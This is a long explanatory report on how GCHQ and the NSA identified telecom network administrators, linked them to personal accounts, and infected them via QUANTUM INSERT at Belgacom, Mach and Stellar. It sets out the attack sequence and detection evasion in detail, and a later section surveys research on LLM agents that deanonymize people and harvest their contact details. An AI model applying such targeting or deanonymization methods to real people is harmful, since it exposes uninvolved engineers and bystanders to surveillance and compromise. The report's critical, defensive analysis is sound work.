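The presenters planned to merge all four kinds of evidence into one list of NOC address ranges, with a confidence level for each range. They wanted to do this because the methods were not equally reliable and would find different NOCs depending on where the agencies were listening. If a company's engineers and routers are all in one country, their traffic may never cross an international cable. An agency that taps only those cables will miss that traffic, but a port scan could still find the NOC.

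The slides contain no formula for confidence. They describe the analysts as "looking to develop" a way of combining the results, so this part was still a plan. Overlapping evidence would have made it harder. For example, a single telnet session can supply both the access list and the successful login, and a program that counted them as two independent signs would be too confident. An address is a much better candidate if it appears in an access list and a port scan also finds it running the right services.

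### Where the inferences fail

Even a correct address may not identify one person, because companies often send all their employees' web traffic through a gateway, which makes everyone behind it appear to outsiders to have the same address. The GCHQ and CSEC presenters planned to check for gateways inside each NOC's range. At Belgacom, GCHQ found the fixed web gateways and the range of addresses that engineers used, and had to adapt its attack to pick out individuals behind a shared gateway.

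Different people also use the same address over time, so the NSA specialist wanted to count only those who had used it at about the time of the SSH session. His telnet method was looser and counted logins "within the recent past", even though an access list can be years old. Administrators tend to add entries when a contractor arrives and forget to remove them when the contractor leaves.

Both teams tried to filter out password guessers, but their filters can't catch one who has guessed correctly. An intruder with a stolen password also logs in successfully and runs commands, so by the specialist's test, a Chinese or Russian hacker inside a Kenyan router would have looked like a Kenyan administrator. The specialist knew that other countries hacked routers, since his next post was about detecting them, but he did not suggest using that work to remove such intruders from his list.

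Incomplete configurations cause a less obvious error. If the copy breaks off partway through the access list, the analyst may mistake the remaining addresses for the full list. The missing ones could include the NOC's, while the remaining ones belong to a supplier with occasional access. This error doesn't arise if the copy breaks off before the list, because the analyst then gets no addresses and knows it.

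Outsourcing is the most awkward case for this inference. Many organisations pay a contractor to run their network, and the addresses in the access list then belong to the contractor, which may be in another country. The contractor's engineers do administer the network, so they are useful to the agency. But they also look after other customers' networks, and hacking them puts all of those customers at risk. Neither the posts nor the slides discuss this.

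No published document says how often the methods picked the wrong address, or that NOCTURNAL SURGE found the engineers at Belgacom. The Intercept's reconstruction places the tool in the preparations for the attack. Three consecutive slides in the NOC presentation, including one headed "NOC IP range search in MUTANT BROTH", have the same titles as three in the GCHQ presentation on Belgacom, which is some support for a connection. The head of the Network Analysis Centre presented both and may well have reused the material. But those slides are about the later search for people, and the Belgacom presentation doesn't say how GCHQ found the address range.

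### The United Nations routers

Libroot's finding on the United Nations Assistance Mission for Iraq (UNAMI) is better evidence that the NSA held the configurations its specialist wanted to search. According to Electrospaces (2026), a blog that summarises Libroot's work, the finding rests on a screenshot in *VPN SigDev Basics* that shows a DISCOROUTE search for encryption keys from the mission's routers.

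The screenshot largely supports Libroot's conclusion that the agency had the full configurations. All eleven visible results, dated between January 2009 and June 2010, carry the tag for the command that makes a router print its current configuration. Six of the routers have "UNAMI" in their names, and one router's login banner, shown below the results, warns anybody without the mission's authorisation to leave. All eleven results also came from port 23, so the mission's staff were apparently managing routers by telnet, as the specialist's method required. Ten of them came from one collection site, probably a British one, since its code begins with "UK".

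Libroot's count of at least eleven routers is less certain. Three of the results have the same router name, "kuw-hub", and two of those also match in date and size, so they may be copies of one session. The total could also be far higher, because the screen shows only the top of a list of at least 200 results, and some of the others may have been UN routers.

The slides were about virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted tunnels that connect offices or remote staff, and showed analysts how to search configurations for the tunnels' keys. They don't show anyone using these files to find the mission's administrators. But they also told analysts investigating a VPN to check "sys admin chatter", meaning intercepted messages in which administrators passed each other the keys or other details of the set-up.

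### What an eavesdropper can still see

An administrator who uses only SSH sends no readable configuration across the internet, which defeats both the method the specialist used on the Kenyan router and GCHQ's analysis of telnet sessions. The connection records remain, and the specialist's SSH method needed only those.

A VPN hides more if engineers connect to it first and reach the company's routers through it. An eavesdropper outside then sees a connection between an engineer's laptop and the VPN's gateway. From this the eavesdropper can tell that somebody at that address probably works for the company, and when they are connected, but not which routers they went on to manage or whether they are an engineer at all, since the sales staff may use the same gateway. The NSA was already collecting records of such connections in 2011, in a database of VPN metadata called TOYGRIPPE.

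Cloud consoles, the websites where customers manage the computers they rent, leave an eavesdropper even less evidence. An engineer's browser makes an encrypted connection to the provider, as other customers' browsers do, so the eavesdropper can tell which provider it is but usually not whose machines the engineer is managing. The company may also have no router of its own with an access list to copy. The provider knows whose machines they are, so its login records would be more useful to a spy than the traffic.

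Companies can also hide their management services from port scans. Kirsch and colleagues proposed TCP Stealth, in which a server ignores connection requests unless the first packet contains a secret token. Someone copying traffic would still see the administrator's connections, but they would look like ordinary ones.

None of this helps if an intruder can take the configuration from the router itself, as Chinese hackers have done at phone companies. *Is your router security strong enough to stop Russia's FSB* (Bhatnagar, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, summarises a joint warning from the NSA, the FBI and other agencies about a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB, that looks for internet-exposed routers with default or weak SNMP passwords and copies their configuration files. In a separate notice about Russian military intelligence, the NSA advises owners of small office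 and home routers to change default passwords and turn off remote management. A stolen configuration contains the same access lists as an intercepted one, so whoever has it can start looking for the administrators without having seen them log in.

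## Linking an address to a named person and a personal account

To use an attack such as QUANTUM INSERT, the NSA specialist needed a selector for the administrator as well as the administrator's internet address. Spam email was an alternative, but he thought people had become too wary of it over the previous five to ten years.

### Why work email was little use

Anyone can look up the contact for a network in the public registers of internet addresses and domain names. The NSA specialist had tried this without much luck, because he usually found an official email address on the administrator's own network and he wanted "a personal webmail or facebook account".

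He didn't explain the difference, but the route the traffic takes is probably the reason. An engineer who reads work email connects to a server inside the company, so the traffic may never cross a cable that the agency taps. In 2012, traffic from Kenya to Facebook or Yahoo would often have left the country, carrying a cookie that identified the account.

The specialist knew two ways to find an administrator's private account by hand. He could search the agency's intercepted data for the person's other selectors, or search the web for forum posts the administrator had signed with both a work and a private address. Either would have taken time for each administrator, so he proposed a third that a program could carry out.

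### Matching addresses to logins

The NSA's collection system generated metadata for almost every session it intercepted, including "Active User" events, which showed that somebody had logged in to an account from a particular address. His program would take the addresses that probably belonged to administrators, find every login from them to Hotmail, Yahoo, Facebook and similar services, and save the account names.

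For administrators who used SSH, he would keep only the logins close in time to an SSH session, though he did not say how close.

The method therefore depends on administrators checking a private account from the same address at about the time they are working on a router. Plenty of people do this, but someone who reads private messages only on a phone, over the mobile network, would not appear in the results. Colleagues who never touch a router would appear if they shared the administrator's address and logged in to Facebook around the same time, because a login record doesn't include the user's job.

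### How GCHQ did it with cookies

GCHQ had a working system for the same step, built around the target detection identifier (TDI). GCHQ's *Target Detection Identifiers* (2009) defines a TDI as a definite sign of presence that is "unique and persistent for a user/machine". The agency had found 70 types by March 2009, and each had taken about 250 hours of work. Most of the examples on the slides are cookies.

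Some of these cookies identify a user and others identify a machine. One Yahoo cookie, for example, gave GCHQ the account name, while another marked the browser. Machine cookies are useful to a spy too, because an engineer's laptop has the same one at home as in the office, even if the engineer hasn't logged in to anything.

Each time GCHQ's equipment detected a TDI on a cable, it could record what the agency called a presence event. *Black Hole Analytics* (2009), a GCHQ briefing on its new analysis tools, describes this as a record that an identifier was online at a given IP address and time. The MUTANT BROTH database held the previous six months of these events. A second database, AUTO ASSOC, stored links between identifiers, so an analyst who had somebody's Yahoo account could look for their other accounts.

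An analyst could enter an address into MUTANT BROTH to find the accounts people had used from it, or enter an account to find the addresses it had been used from. The Intercept (2015) reported that MUTANT BROTH gave access to more than 18 billion records from one six-month period in 2007 and 2008. Analysts did not need a warrant for each search and only had to type a short justification, because the agency regarded metadata as less intrusive than the content of messages.

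GCHQ entered addresses it associated with Belgacom into MUTANT BROTH and found the Google, Yahoo and LinkedIn accounts of three engineers. It also used the system on Facebook cookies that it believed belonged to staff of the SIM card maker Gemalto in France and Poland.

The Belgacom matches seem to have been correct. The Intercept confirmed the identities of the three engineers named in the documents and contacted them, but they declined to comment. This doesn't give an error rate, because nobody outside GCHQ knows how many other accounts the search returned or how many the analysts discarded.

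GCHQ could also check a match in ways the NSA specialist did not mention. GCHQ's *Mobile Networks in My NOC World* describes a team's search for NOC, maintenance and security staff, and notes that some used LinkedIn. A LinkedIn account is especially helpful because the profile usually gives a job title. The team also identified laptops and the owners of the TDIs it had collected.

Belgacom's shared gateways made this harder. A research problem book that GCHQ wrote for mathematicians in about 2011 (GCHQ, 2016) describes a partial solution. The agency condensed several technical details that a browser sends with each request into a short fingerprint, which could "approximately distinguish" the computers behind a gateway. Two identical office computers might well have had the same fingerprint, so a cookie was better evidence when there was one.

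### The master list

The specialist would have built his master list by running his program on every router configuration in DISCOROUTE. Each entry would have paired a network with the personal accounts of its probable administrators. When a network became a target, the NSA's hacking unit would have queried the database and automatically queued those accounts for attack.

He said the agency already had the data and lacked only the program to combine it, which "someone would have to" write. So The Intercept (2014) reported that he "aspired" to create the list. No published document shows that anyone at the NSA created it.

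In its reconstruction of the Belgacom attack, The Intercept wrote that GCHQ "maintains special databases" with details of the computers that NOC engineers and administrators use worldwide. The published slides support a weaker claim. NOCTURNAL SURGE found only ranges of addresses, and the GCHQ and CSEC presenters wrote that they still needed the staff's selectors, which they planned to get in a separate search. The reporters may have seen other files, but the public evidence suggests that GCHQ had a partial list of address ranges and looked up the staff after choosing a company.

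With MUTANT BROTH, though, GCHQ hardly needed a list of people. It already stored everybody's identifiers for six months, so an analyst who became interested in a phone company could search for its engineers' accounts the same day, provided their traffic had crossed a cable the agency was tapping. A master list would have saved some of that work, but the decision to keep the records mattered more, both for the engineers and for everyone else.

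### What the errors mean for bystanders

Neither agency published figures for how often its matches were wrong. In this example, the numbers are invented and each account belongs to a different person.

Suppose an analyst links the addresses that a phone company's administrators probably use to 60 personal accounts. Of these, 12 belong to administrators. The other 48 belong to people such as sales staff, visitors and customers who later received one of the addresses. The analyst then keeps only the accounts that were active around the time of an SSH session.

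| Invented example | Accounts | Administrators' | Other people's | Correct | Administrators missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All logins from the addresses | 60 | 12 | 48 | 20% | 0 |
| Only logins close in time to an SSH session | 15 | 9 | 6 | 60% | 3 |

The time window raises the method's precision (the share of its matches that are correct) from 20% to 60% and lowers its recall (the share of the real administrators that it finds) from 100% to 75%. This is a very good trade for a spy, because one administrator's computer may be enough to get into the network, so missing three administrators doesn't matter much.

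The window would also reduce the number of bystanders attacked from 48 to 6 if the agency attacked every account on the list. If the agency attacked the accounts in random order and stopped at the first administrator, the window would reduce the average number of bystanders attacked from 3.7 to 0.6. The specialist wanted to queue all the accounts for a network automatically, which is closer to the first case.

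The proposal covered networks all over the world. With six bystanders per network, as in this invented example, a list covering 1,000 networks would contain 6,000 people who do not run any of them. The 9,000 administrators on the list would not be suspected of anything either, so "correct" here only means useful to the agency.

GCHQ warned researchers in its problem book that tolerance for false positives was very low. An analyst might have time to follow up three leads if one was probably of interest, but would have little use for three hundred with only five good ones. The filtered list in the example would easily meet that standard, even though two in five of the people on it are the wrong ones. GCHQ's concern here was wasting analysts' time rather than harming the people they looked at, and automating the attack would have removed much of even that restraint.

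### Operation Wylekey

The best account of how far GCHQ went in researching one employee comes from an operation against clearing houses, the companies that handle billing between mobile networks. When a customer uses a phone abroad, the foreign network charges the customer's own network through a clearing house. A few clearing houses therefore hold connection data from many phone companies.

Operation Wylekey, like the one against Belgacom, was one of three operations that GCHQ's Network Analysis Centre sponsored through MyNOC. The slides by the centre's head mention it in a single line. Nearly everything else public about it comes from Der Spiegel's *GCHQ Used Fake LinkedIn Pages to Target Engineers* (2013), for which the magazine's reporters viewed a GCHQ presentation and other secret documents. The companies on GCHQ's list included Mach, Syniverse and Bern-based Comfone, which together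 dominated the business.

Der Spiegel reported that the spies first used open sources such as LinkedIn to find out who worked for a company, and that they seemed most interested in IT staff and network administrators. At Mach, they "identified three network engineers" to target and also came across a computer expert at the company's branch in India.

GCHQ drew a chart of this man's digital life, with his name in red crosshairs. It showed his work and private computers, including a "suspected tablet PC", and listed his Skype username, his Gmail account, his profile on a social network, and the IP addresses he used for work and at home. The presentation then listed him as a target. Der Spiegel contacted him but did not publish his name, and nothing in its article suggests that he had done anything to attract a spy agency's interest apart from working at Mach.

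According to Der Spiegel, GCHQ also gained access to the cookies on his computers. It may well have obtained them without touching his machines, since it was already collecting cookies from intercepted traffic and the magazine describes the chart as preparation for the attack.

GCHQ then prepared "six targeting packs for key individuals" at Mach. Der Spiegel describes these as digital weapons customised for the victims' computers, but the phrase could equally mean files of selectors and technical details for the hackers to use. The article doesn't make clear whether the three engineers and the man in India were among the six. Der Spiegel also reports that GCHQ used QUANTUM INSERT in the operation.

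GCHQ regarded Wylekey as a great success. One summary said that it had produced detailed information about Mach's infrastructure, its business and various key people. Another document claimed "knowledge of and access to encrypted links" between the clearing houses and mobile operators. It is unclear from the quoted words whether GCHQ could read what passed over those links or only had access to them.

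By the time Der Spiegel asked for comment, Mach had split in two. Syniverse, which owned one part, said there were no known breaches of its data centres or Mach's by any government agency. The other part, Starhome Mach, said it was immediately starting a full security audit and had recently moved its platform to mostly new hardware. Comfone said it knew of no British intrusion. LinkedIn said nobody had notified it of the alleged activity and it would not authorise such use of its site. GCHQ did not comment.

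None of the companies' replies contradicts the documents. Syniverse's statement was about data centres, while the method goes through employees' computers. A company that had not noticed an intrusion would also give the same answer as a company that had never been breached. Starhome Mach's new hardware may have removed evidence of an earlier break-in.

### Finding staff when most web traffic is encrypted

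Encryption has damaged the matching of cookies more than any other step in the old method. GCHQ could collect cookies in bulk because browsers sent so many of them unencrypted. Most websites now encrypt the whole exchange, so someone tapping a cable can usually tell that a person at a phone company's address is using LinkedIn, but not whose account it is. LinkedIn still has the login records, and a spy who obtained them could do the same matching.

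But GCHQ's search at Mach began with the company's name and its employees' public profiles, an approach that doesn't require intercepted traffic and has become easier since 2011. A professional profile often gives a person's employer, job title and the systems they look after. *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026) describes a defensive project on whaling, which is phishing aimed at senior or otherwise important people. Its template for what an AI agent should gather from public sources includes a person's social media accounts, talks and professional roles. It also includes the channels they mainly use, such as work email, personal email or messaging apps, which is close to what the NSA specialist wanted to know.

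**Code repositories.** When software engineers work on a public project, each change they make, called a commit, carries their name and an email address, which may be a personal one. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, uses that address to link the commit to an account.

GitHub Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub, scrambles the personal part of each email address. In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026), researchers computed the scrambled form of the addresses that GitHub generates for each account and looked for matches. They used patterns of activity to identify some of the remaining authors. When they checked their results against 28,896 accounts whose owners were already known, at least 98% of their assignments were correct in every period and region. They could assign about three-quarters of commits from 2023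 to 2025. This method links commits to a GitHub account and doesn't reveal a private email address, but many people put their real name and employer on their account.

The link can also be false. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) reports that an attacker could add someone else's email address to their own account if no other account was using it, and that GitHub would then credit commits with that address to the attacker. A spy who trusted this attribution could pursue the wrong person.

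**Brokers and breaches.** Data brokers buy personal records, combine them and sell the results, mostly to marketers and recruiters. These can include a named employee's private email address and mobile number. Stolen customer databases can link a name to a private address for free. When someone registers for a professional network with a private email address, perhaps to keep the account when they change jobs, the company's records connect that address to their professional identity. If those records leak, the person can't withdraw the connection. Broker records and stolen databases both go out of date, and brokers in particular mix up people with similar names.

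Language models can now do the reading and comparing that used to take an investigator hours. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents and security, describes a system that Kim and colleagues built in 2025, in which several agents searched the web for people's contact details. The system collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4% accuracy.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested the harder task of identifying people who write under a pseudonym. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each person had written. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no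 answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

They also worked in the other direction, from a known professional to a pseudonymous account, which is much closer to the NSA specialist's problem. They searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for matches to 987 LinkedIn profiles. A language model first summarised what each account's posts revealed about its owner. For each LinkedIn profile, the software then picked out the 100 most similar summaries, one model chose the most likely match, and a stronger model checked the choice. At 99% precision, the method found 45.1% of the matching accounts, while an older technique without language models found 0.1%.

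Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most because they had been willing to link their accounts publicly. Every LinkedIn profile in the second test also had a matching account. An engineer who keeps work and private life apart might have no matching account, and a careless searcher could then choose a stranger's account by mistake.

Leaving out names is weak protection. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews about work from public facts about real people, then asked AI agents to identify the subjects. The best agent identified nearly half. When the researchers masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that agents had already solved, at least one agent could still identify the subject in 85.3% of them from the remaining career details.

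Some models can identify the account behind a comment from its text alone. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic AI model, single Reddit comments without web access or a list of candidates. It identified the right username for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. A username is not a legal name, but it gives a searcher a history of posts to work from.

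A model's ability to recognise a writer from their text depends heavily on how much of that person's writing was in its training data. Desai and colleagues found that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, recognised fewer than 2% of texts by writers it reported not knowing at all. A network engineer who rarely posts would probably be hard to identify this way, even if a LinkedIn profile gives their name and job.

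## Infecting engineers through LinkedIn, and what followed at Belgacom

Once GCHQ had the cookies of three Belgacom engineers, it used QUANTUM INSERT to get spying software onto their computers.

### How QUANTUM INSERT works

On an unencrypted connection, a browser can't check who answered its request for a page, so it accepts the first reply that matches the request. An attacker who can read the request in transit can therefore send the browser a fake page by replying before the real site does.

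The NSA's *Tailored Access Operations*, a set of slides on the hacking unit's tools, shows the sequence for somebody using Yahoo. For an engineer using LinkedIn, it would go like this:

1. An analyst enters the engineer's selector, such as a LinkedIn cookie, into the system that monitors a cable.
2. The engineer opens LinkedIn. The browser's request crosses the cable with the cookie in it, and the monitoring equipment recognises the cookie.
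3. The equipment alerts a fast server, which sends the browser a reply that appears to come from LinkedIn.
4. LinkedIn answers the request as usual, but its reply arrives second and the browser ignores it.
5. The forged reply makes the browser contact another of the agency's servers. The NSA calls its servers for this purpose FOXACID.
6. If the browser has a flaw that this server can exploit, and the computer's security software is unlikely to notice, the server installs a small implant.

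The forgery is easier than it sounds because the request contains the details needed to fake a convincing reply. *Deep dive into QUANTUM INSERT* (2015), by the Dutch security company Fox-IT, lists these as the addresses and port numbers of both ends and the sequence numbers that keep the data in order. Fox-IT recreated the attack with three virtual computers and then tested it over the internet. One of the harder parts was finding a provider near its office that would let it send packets with a false source address. The attack also requires a place on the cable from which to read the target's traffic, which most attackers lack but a spy agency may well have.

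Specialists call this a "man-on-the-side" attack, because the attacker can read passing traffic and add to it but can't block it. The real reply still arrives, so the target's network receives two replies with the same sequence number but different contents. Fox-IT published tools that look for such pairs, but warned that an attacker could evade them, for instance by forging a message that closes the connection before the real reply arrives. A CSEC slide describes much the same test, so at least one Five Eyes agency knew how to detect such attacks by others.

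The first implant provided only initial access. The NSA's version, VALIDATOR, contacted the agency for instructions, and analysts then checked the target's identity and location under the rules that protect Americans. If the target passed, operators loaded a more capable implant. So the NSA did have a safeguard of the kind The Intercept could not find in the specialist's posts, but the agency applied it after breaking into the computer.

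The NSA had used QUANTUM INSERT since 2005. In 2010, its hacking unit used the technique to place 300 implants on targets it could not exploit by any other means, according to *There is More Than One Way to QUANTUM*, the agency's one-page table of QUANTUM techniques. *How to Detect Sneaky NSA 'Quantum Insert' Attacks* (Zetter, 2015) also describes it as useful against machines that phishing can't reach.

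The same table describes the technique as hijacking connections to "a terrorist web site". The NSA's *DGO Enables Endpoint Implants via QUANTUMTHEORY* (2011) reports an opportunity to use it on Badruddin Haqqani, a senior leader of a militant network in Pakistan that had attacked coalition forces in Afghanistan. Few people would object to that target, but GCHQ used the same technique on Belgacom staff who were looking at LinkedIn.

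### The fake recruiter who never existed

Many people have misunderstood the Belgacom attack as one that used fake LinkedIn accounts, with a spy posing as a recruiter or colleague to persuade an engineer to open something. The misunderstanding probably began with Der Spiegel's headline, which referred to "fake LinkedIn pages", and with an article that called them fake profiles. LinkedIn told Der Spiegel that it did not sanction creating or using fake profiles. IT Pro's *GCHQ 'hacked oil body OPEC'* described a similar operation as social engineering, or tricking a person into helping the attacker.

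GCHQ wrote that it had developed a QUANTUM INSERT capability for LinkedIn and later enhanced it "to allow shots on LinkedIn". A shot is one attempt to insert a forged reply. The engineers visited the real site on their own, and GCHQ interfered with the connection. GCHQ doesn't mention contacting the engineers in the slides.

Training in how to recognise phishing would not have helped the engineers, because the attack involved no suspicious message or odd-looking link. Staying off LinkedIn would have helped only until GCHQ chose another site. Its analysts had noticed that Belgacom staff also used Slashdot, a technology news site, and according to the NSA's slides, GCHQ could aim the attack at users of Gmail, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, among others.

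Accounts differ on what the engineers saw. Der Spiegel and The Intercept describe a malicious page that looked like LinkedIn. In the NSA's slides, the target's real Yahoo page loads while the browser contacts FOXACID in the background. According to Fox-IT, a forged reply can produce either result. The Belgacom slides don't show which method GCHQ used. Either way, the engineers would probably have noticed nothing.

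### How often it worked

Der Spiegel quoted a 2012 document that put the success rate per shot for LinkedIn at "greater than 50 percent". Later articles take their figure from this quotation. The figure should not be read as the success rate at Belgacom, where GCHQ had gained access by March 2011.

The quotation doesn't include the number of attempts or a definition of success. A shot could count as successful if the forged reply arrived first, or only if the computer was infected, which is much harder to achieve. The wording that the rate "is looking to be" above half suggests an early estimate.

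The success rate per shot also matters less than it seems, because GCHQ could try again the next time the engineer opened LinkedIn. If every shot had an independent 50% chance, five visits would give a 97% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, since a browser with no exploitable flaw would resist all five. But if a shot failed only because the forged reply arrived too late, the engineer would see the normal page and the agency could wait for another visit.

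Speed depended heavily on where the agency intercepted traffic. Fox-IT found that the attack succeeds more often when the monitoring equipment and the server that sends the forged reply are close to the target. The NSA's table lists a variant called QUANTUMBISCUIT for targets behind large shared gateways. The NSA had limited success with it from headquarters because access to intercepted traffic was too slow there, but noted that GCHQ used it for 80% of its break-ins. Belgacom's engineers were behind such gateways, though the slides about them don't name the variant.

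### What GCHQ wanted from Belgacom

When people use their phones abroad, their mobile data usually travels back to their home network through a roaming exchange (GRX). Belgacom's subsidiary BICS ran one of these. Philippe Langlois, a mobile networks expert, told Der Spiegel that there were several hundred mobile companies worldwide but only about two dozen GRX providers, so breaking into one could give access to the traffic of many phone companies.

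The slides give the operation's "ultimate goal" as access to Belgacom's core GRX routers. GCHQ planned to use that access for man-in-the-middle attacks on targets who were roaming with smartphones. In such an attack, the attacker controls a device that the target's traffic passes through, and so can read, change or block it. Langlois said that an agency in this position could read all of a target's internet communications, track the person's location or put spying software on the phone.

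The Intercept suggested that GCHQ might also have wanted to spy on NATO and the main European Union institutions, all of which were Belgacom customers. That is plausible, but the only aims mentioned in the published documents involve roaming phones and links to other phone companies.

GCHQ put together a team for the operation, code-named Socialist, with network analysts from Cheltenham, Bude and Cyprus and hackers from Cheltenham and Scarborough. The team also included a data miner, an open-source researcher and a VPN specialist. The team's reason for looking for security staff as well as NOC and maintenance staff isn't in the slides, but security staff often have wide access and are the most likely to notice an intruder.

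The team chose LinkedIn after its analysts searched intercepted cookies for sites that the staff used. They also worked out which cables gave the best access to Belgacom's traffic. To avoid attacking everyone behind the shared gateway, they added a "white listing" feature, which presumably restricted the attack to people on a list.

The slides then report the result:

- GCHQ had access to six computers in the address range used by engineers and support staff.
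- It had access to two more in the DMZ, the outer part of a company's network, where it keeps servers that the internet can reach.

Only the six probably came from QUANTUM INSERT. The slides attribute the other two to "prep VA work". VA probably stands for vulnerability assessment, so GCHQ seems to have found flaws in servers exposed to the internet. The documents name only three engineers as targets, so either some of them used more than one computer or GCHQ infected colleagues as well.

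### From eight computers to the roaming traffic

The Intercept has also published three quarterly reviews from GCHQ's Network Analysis Centre, which show how the operation developed during 2011. In its review of January to March, GCHQ (2014) described access "both deep into the network and at the edge of the network". That description fits the six engineers' computers and the two outer ones.

GCHQ took longer to reach the routers, which its July to September review still described as the "end goal". The centre was mapping Belgacom's internal network and advising the hackers on which devices to occupy next. According to the slides, the hackers had by then reached computers with access to the core routers, and the analysts were researching credentials and identifying "engineers/system administrators and their specific roles". GCHQ was therefore still looking for administrators after getting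 in, since the first engineers it infected might not have had the right logins.

The last review, for October to December, describes a second concentrated effort, Socialist II, in which GCHQ tried to work out which mobile operators connected to Belgacom through VPNs, which of those tunnels carried roaming data, and how to extract targets' selectors from it. The review reported "a large number of VPN exploitation opportunities" and called the analysis of Belgacom's network "hugely successful". The Intercept reported that GCHQ did obtain data from the tunnels.

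The Intercept concluded that GCHQ had accomplished its objective, which seems right if the objective was to collect other people's roaming traffic. But the stated reason for wanting the routers was to carry out man-in-the-middle attacks on phones, and none of the published documents reports one.

### How Belgacom found out

Belgacom discovered the intrusion because its email stopped working properly. In the summer of 2012, BICS employees complained that they weren't receiving messages, and the technical staff couldn't find the cause. In June 2013 a Windows update made the mail server's problems much worse, and Microsoft couldn't find the cause either.

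The company's security team then began to suspect a virus, and Belgacom hired Fox-IT. The investigators found files disguised as Microsoft software on the mail server. By then GCHQ had been inside Belgacom's systems for more than two years. People familiar with the case told The Intercept that the malware would probably have stayed hidden for several more years if the server had not malfunctioned.

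The investigators found more than 120 infected systems, including up to 70 personal computers. GCHQ's slides list only eight, so the infection had spread well beyond the first engineers. The attackers collected data in compressed containers with several layers of encryption and sent it out during business hours, when the traffic was less likely to stand out. The investigators could not fully decrypt the containers, so they never established exactly what GCHQ had taken.

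The malware was Regin, which security researchers also found at telecommunications companies, governments and research organisations in other countries. Names in Regin samples, such as "Legspin" and "Hopscotch", also appear in GCHQ documents.

The most serious finding was that someone had compromised the large Cisco routers at the core of Belgacom's international network, probably the same routers GCHQ was approaching in 2011. The evidence for this compromise is thinner than the evidence about the personal computers, because Belgacom allowed only Cisco's employees to handle the routers, so its outside investigators never got to study them.

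How GCHQ got into the routers is also unknown. The obvious guess is that it used the engineers' credentials, since its analysts were researching them at the time. The Intercept could not confirm this and noted that the NSA had other methods, including physically tampering with routers before delivery. The documents and the investigation therefore don't quite prove that GCHQ reached Belgacom's core routers through an engineer's LinkedIn visit, although that is the most likely explanation.

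### Denials and a disputed clean-up

On 16 September 2013, the day the Belgian and Dutch press broke the story, Belgacom said there was "no indication of any impact on the customers or their data". Its executives later told a European Parliament committee that nobody had compromised private communications.

The Intercept called the company's reassurance false. Belgacom's investigators couldn't read the stolen files, so the company had no good basis for reassuring anybody, though it might have defended the wording of its press release because it had not found customer data among them. The executives' statement to the committee went further, and it is very hard to reconcile with GCHQ's own account of extracting selectors from the roaming traffic of Belgacom's customers.

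People also disagree about whether Belgacom removed all the malware. Shortly after it was found on the routers, the company told Fox-IT to stop investigating and write up its findings. Fox-IT's researchers were under a non-disclosure agreement, so they couldn't warn other companies, and Belgacom did not let them remove the malware. On 30 August 2013 parts of it began deleting themselves, apparently because GCHQ had realised the investigators had found it. The investigators had already made copies. Two weeks later, Belgacom's staff, the police and military intelligence tried to remove the rest.

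Belgacom's executives described the clean-up to the parliamentary committee as "meticulous". A source familiar with the investigation told The Intercept that it was "only a partial clean-up" and that some of the malware was probably still there in 2014. This was one anonymous person's belief, and the company did eventually replace thousands of computers at a cost of several million euros. But replacing computers would not have removed any malware from the routers, and no independent expert has been able to report on those. Cisco's engineers knew the equipment best, but Cisco had a commercial interest in its products' reputation.

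The Intercept reported that Belgacom, now called Proximus, later committed more than $55 million to reforming its internal security. The company set up a cyberdefence unit and hired people to try to break into its networks. Britain refused to cooperate with the criminal investigation, according to a prosecutor's report described in The Brussels Times' *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation*.

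### Stellar

GCHQ also listed the staff of much smaller companies. Stellar, a German firm with 28 employees, provides satellite internet access to remote places such as oil platforms and refugee camps. A 26-page GCHQ document set out what the agency knew about Stellar and two other German satellite companies, Cetel and IABG. *‘A’ for Angela Merkel* (Poitras, Rosenbach and Stark, 2014) reported from the document that GCHQ wanted to identify the companies' employees, especially engineers, and have them "tasked", intelligence jargon for putting someone under surveillance.

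Nobody appears to have suspected these people of anything. The Intercept thought GCHQ's real targets were probably the companies' customers, who in Cetel's case included governments with offices in Africa and the Middle East.

Reports differ on how many of Stellar's employees were on the list and what GCHQ did to them. Deutsche Welle's *Cracked satellites* (2014), based on an interview with Stellar's chief executive, Christian Steffen, gives the same number as Poitras and colleagues.

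| Report | Employees, including Steffen | What GCHQ did, according to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Poitras and colleagues, March 2014 | 16 | Listed their names and email addresses |
| Deutsche Welle, April 2014 | 16 | Allegedly monitored their business email |
| The Intercept, September 2014 | 10 | Named them as people to identify and task |
| eWeek | 10 | Compromised their computers |

Both counts may be correct if the paper has 16 email addresses but names only ten people for surveillance. Neither article explains the difference. eWeek's version goes further than the reporting it summarises, because listing someone for surveillance is not the same as hacking their computer. The safest reading is that GCHQ listed at least ten of Stellar's 28 employees for surveillance, and that nobody has shown how many it hacked, if any.

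There is better evidence that GCHQ got into the company's systems. Reporters showed the paper to Steffen and three of the listed employees, who recognised their central server and mail server in it. The paper also contained an internal table of which customers used which satellite transponders, and the password for an important customer's central server. Steffen said the hacked server had always been behind the company's firewall, so an intruder must have broken into the network first. "This is really disturbing," said Ali Fares, the head of IT, who was also on the list.

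Stellar's chief engineer thought an agency could use the data to cut off internet access in entire African countries. There is no sign in the reporting that GCHQ intended to do this, but the theft put at risk many people who had never heard of Stellar.

None of the reports describes GCHQ using QUANTUM INSERT at Stellar. According to Poitras and colleagues, the operation mainly targeted the exchange points through which the ground stations sent their customers' traffic to the internet. So the reports show that GCHQ treated engineers at Stellar, a small supplier, as surveillance targets, but not that it attacked them the way it attacked Belgacom's engineers.

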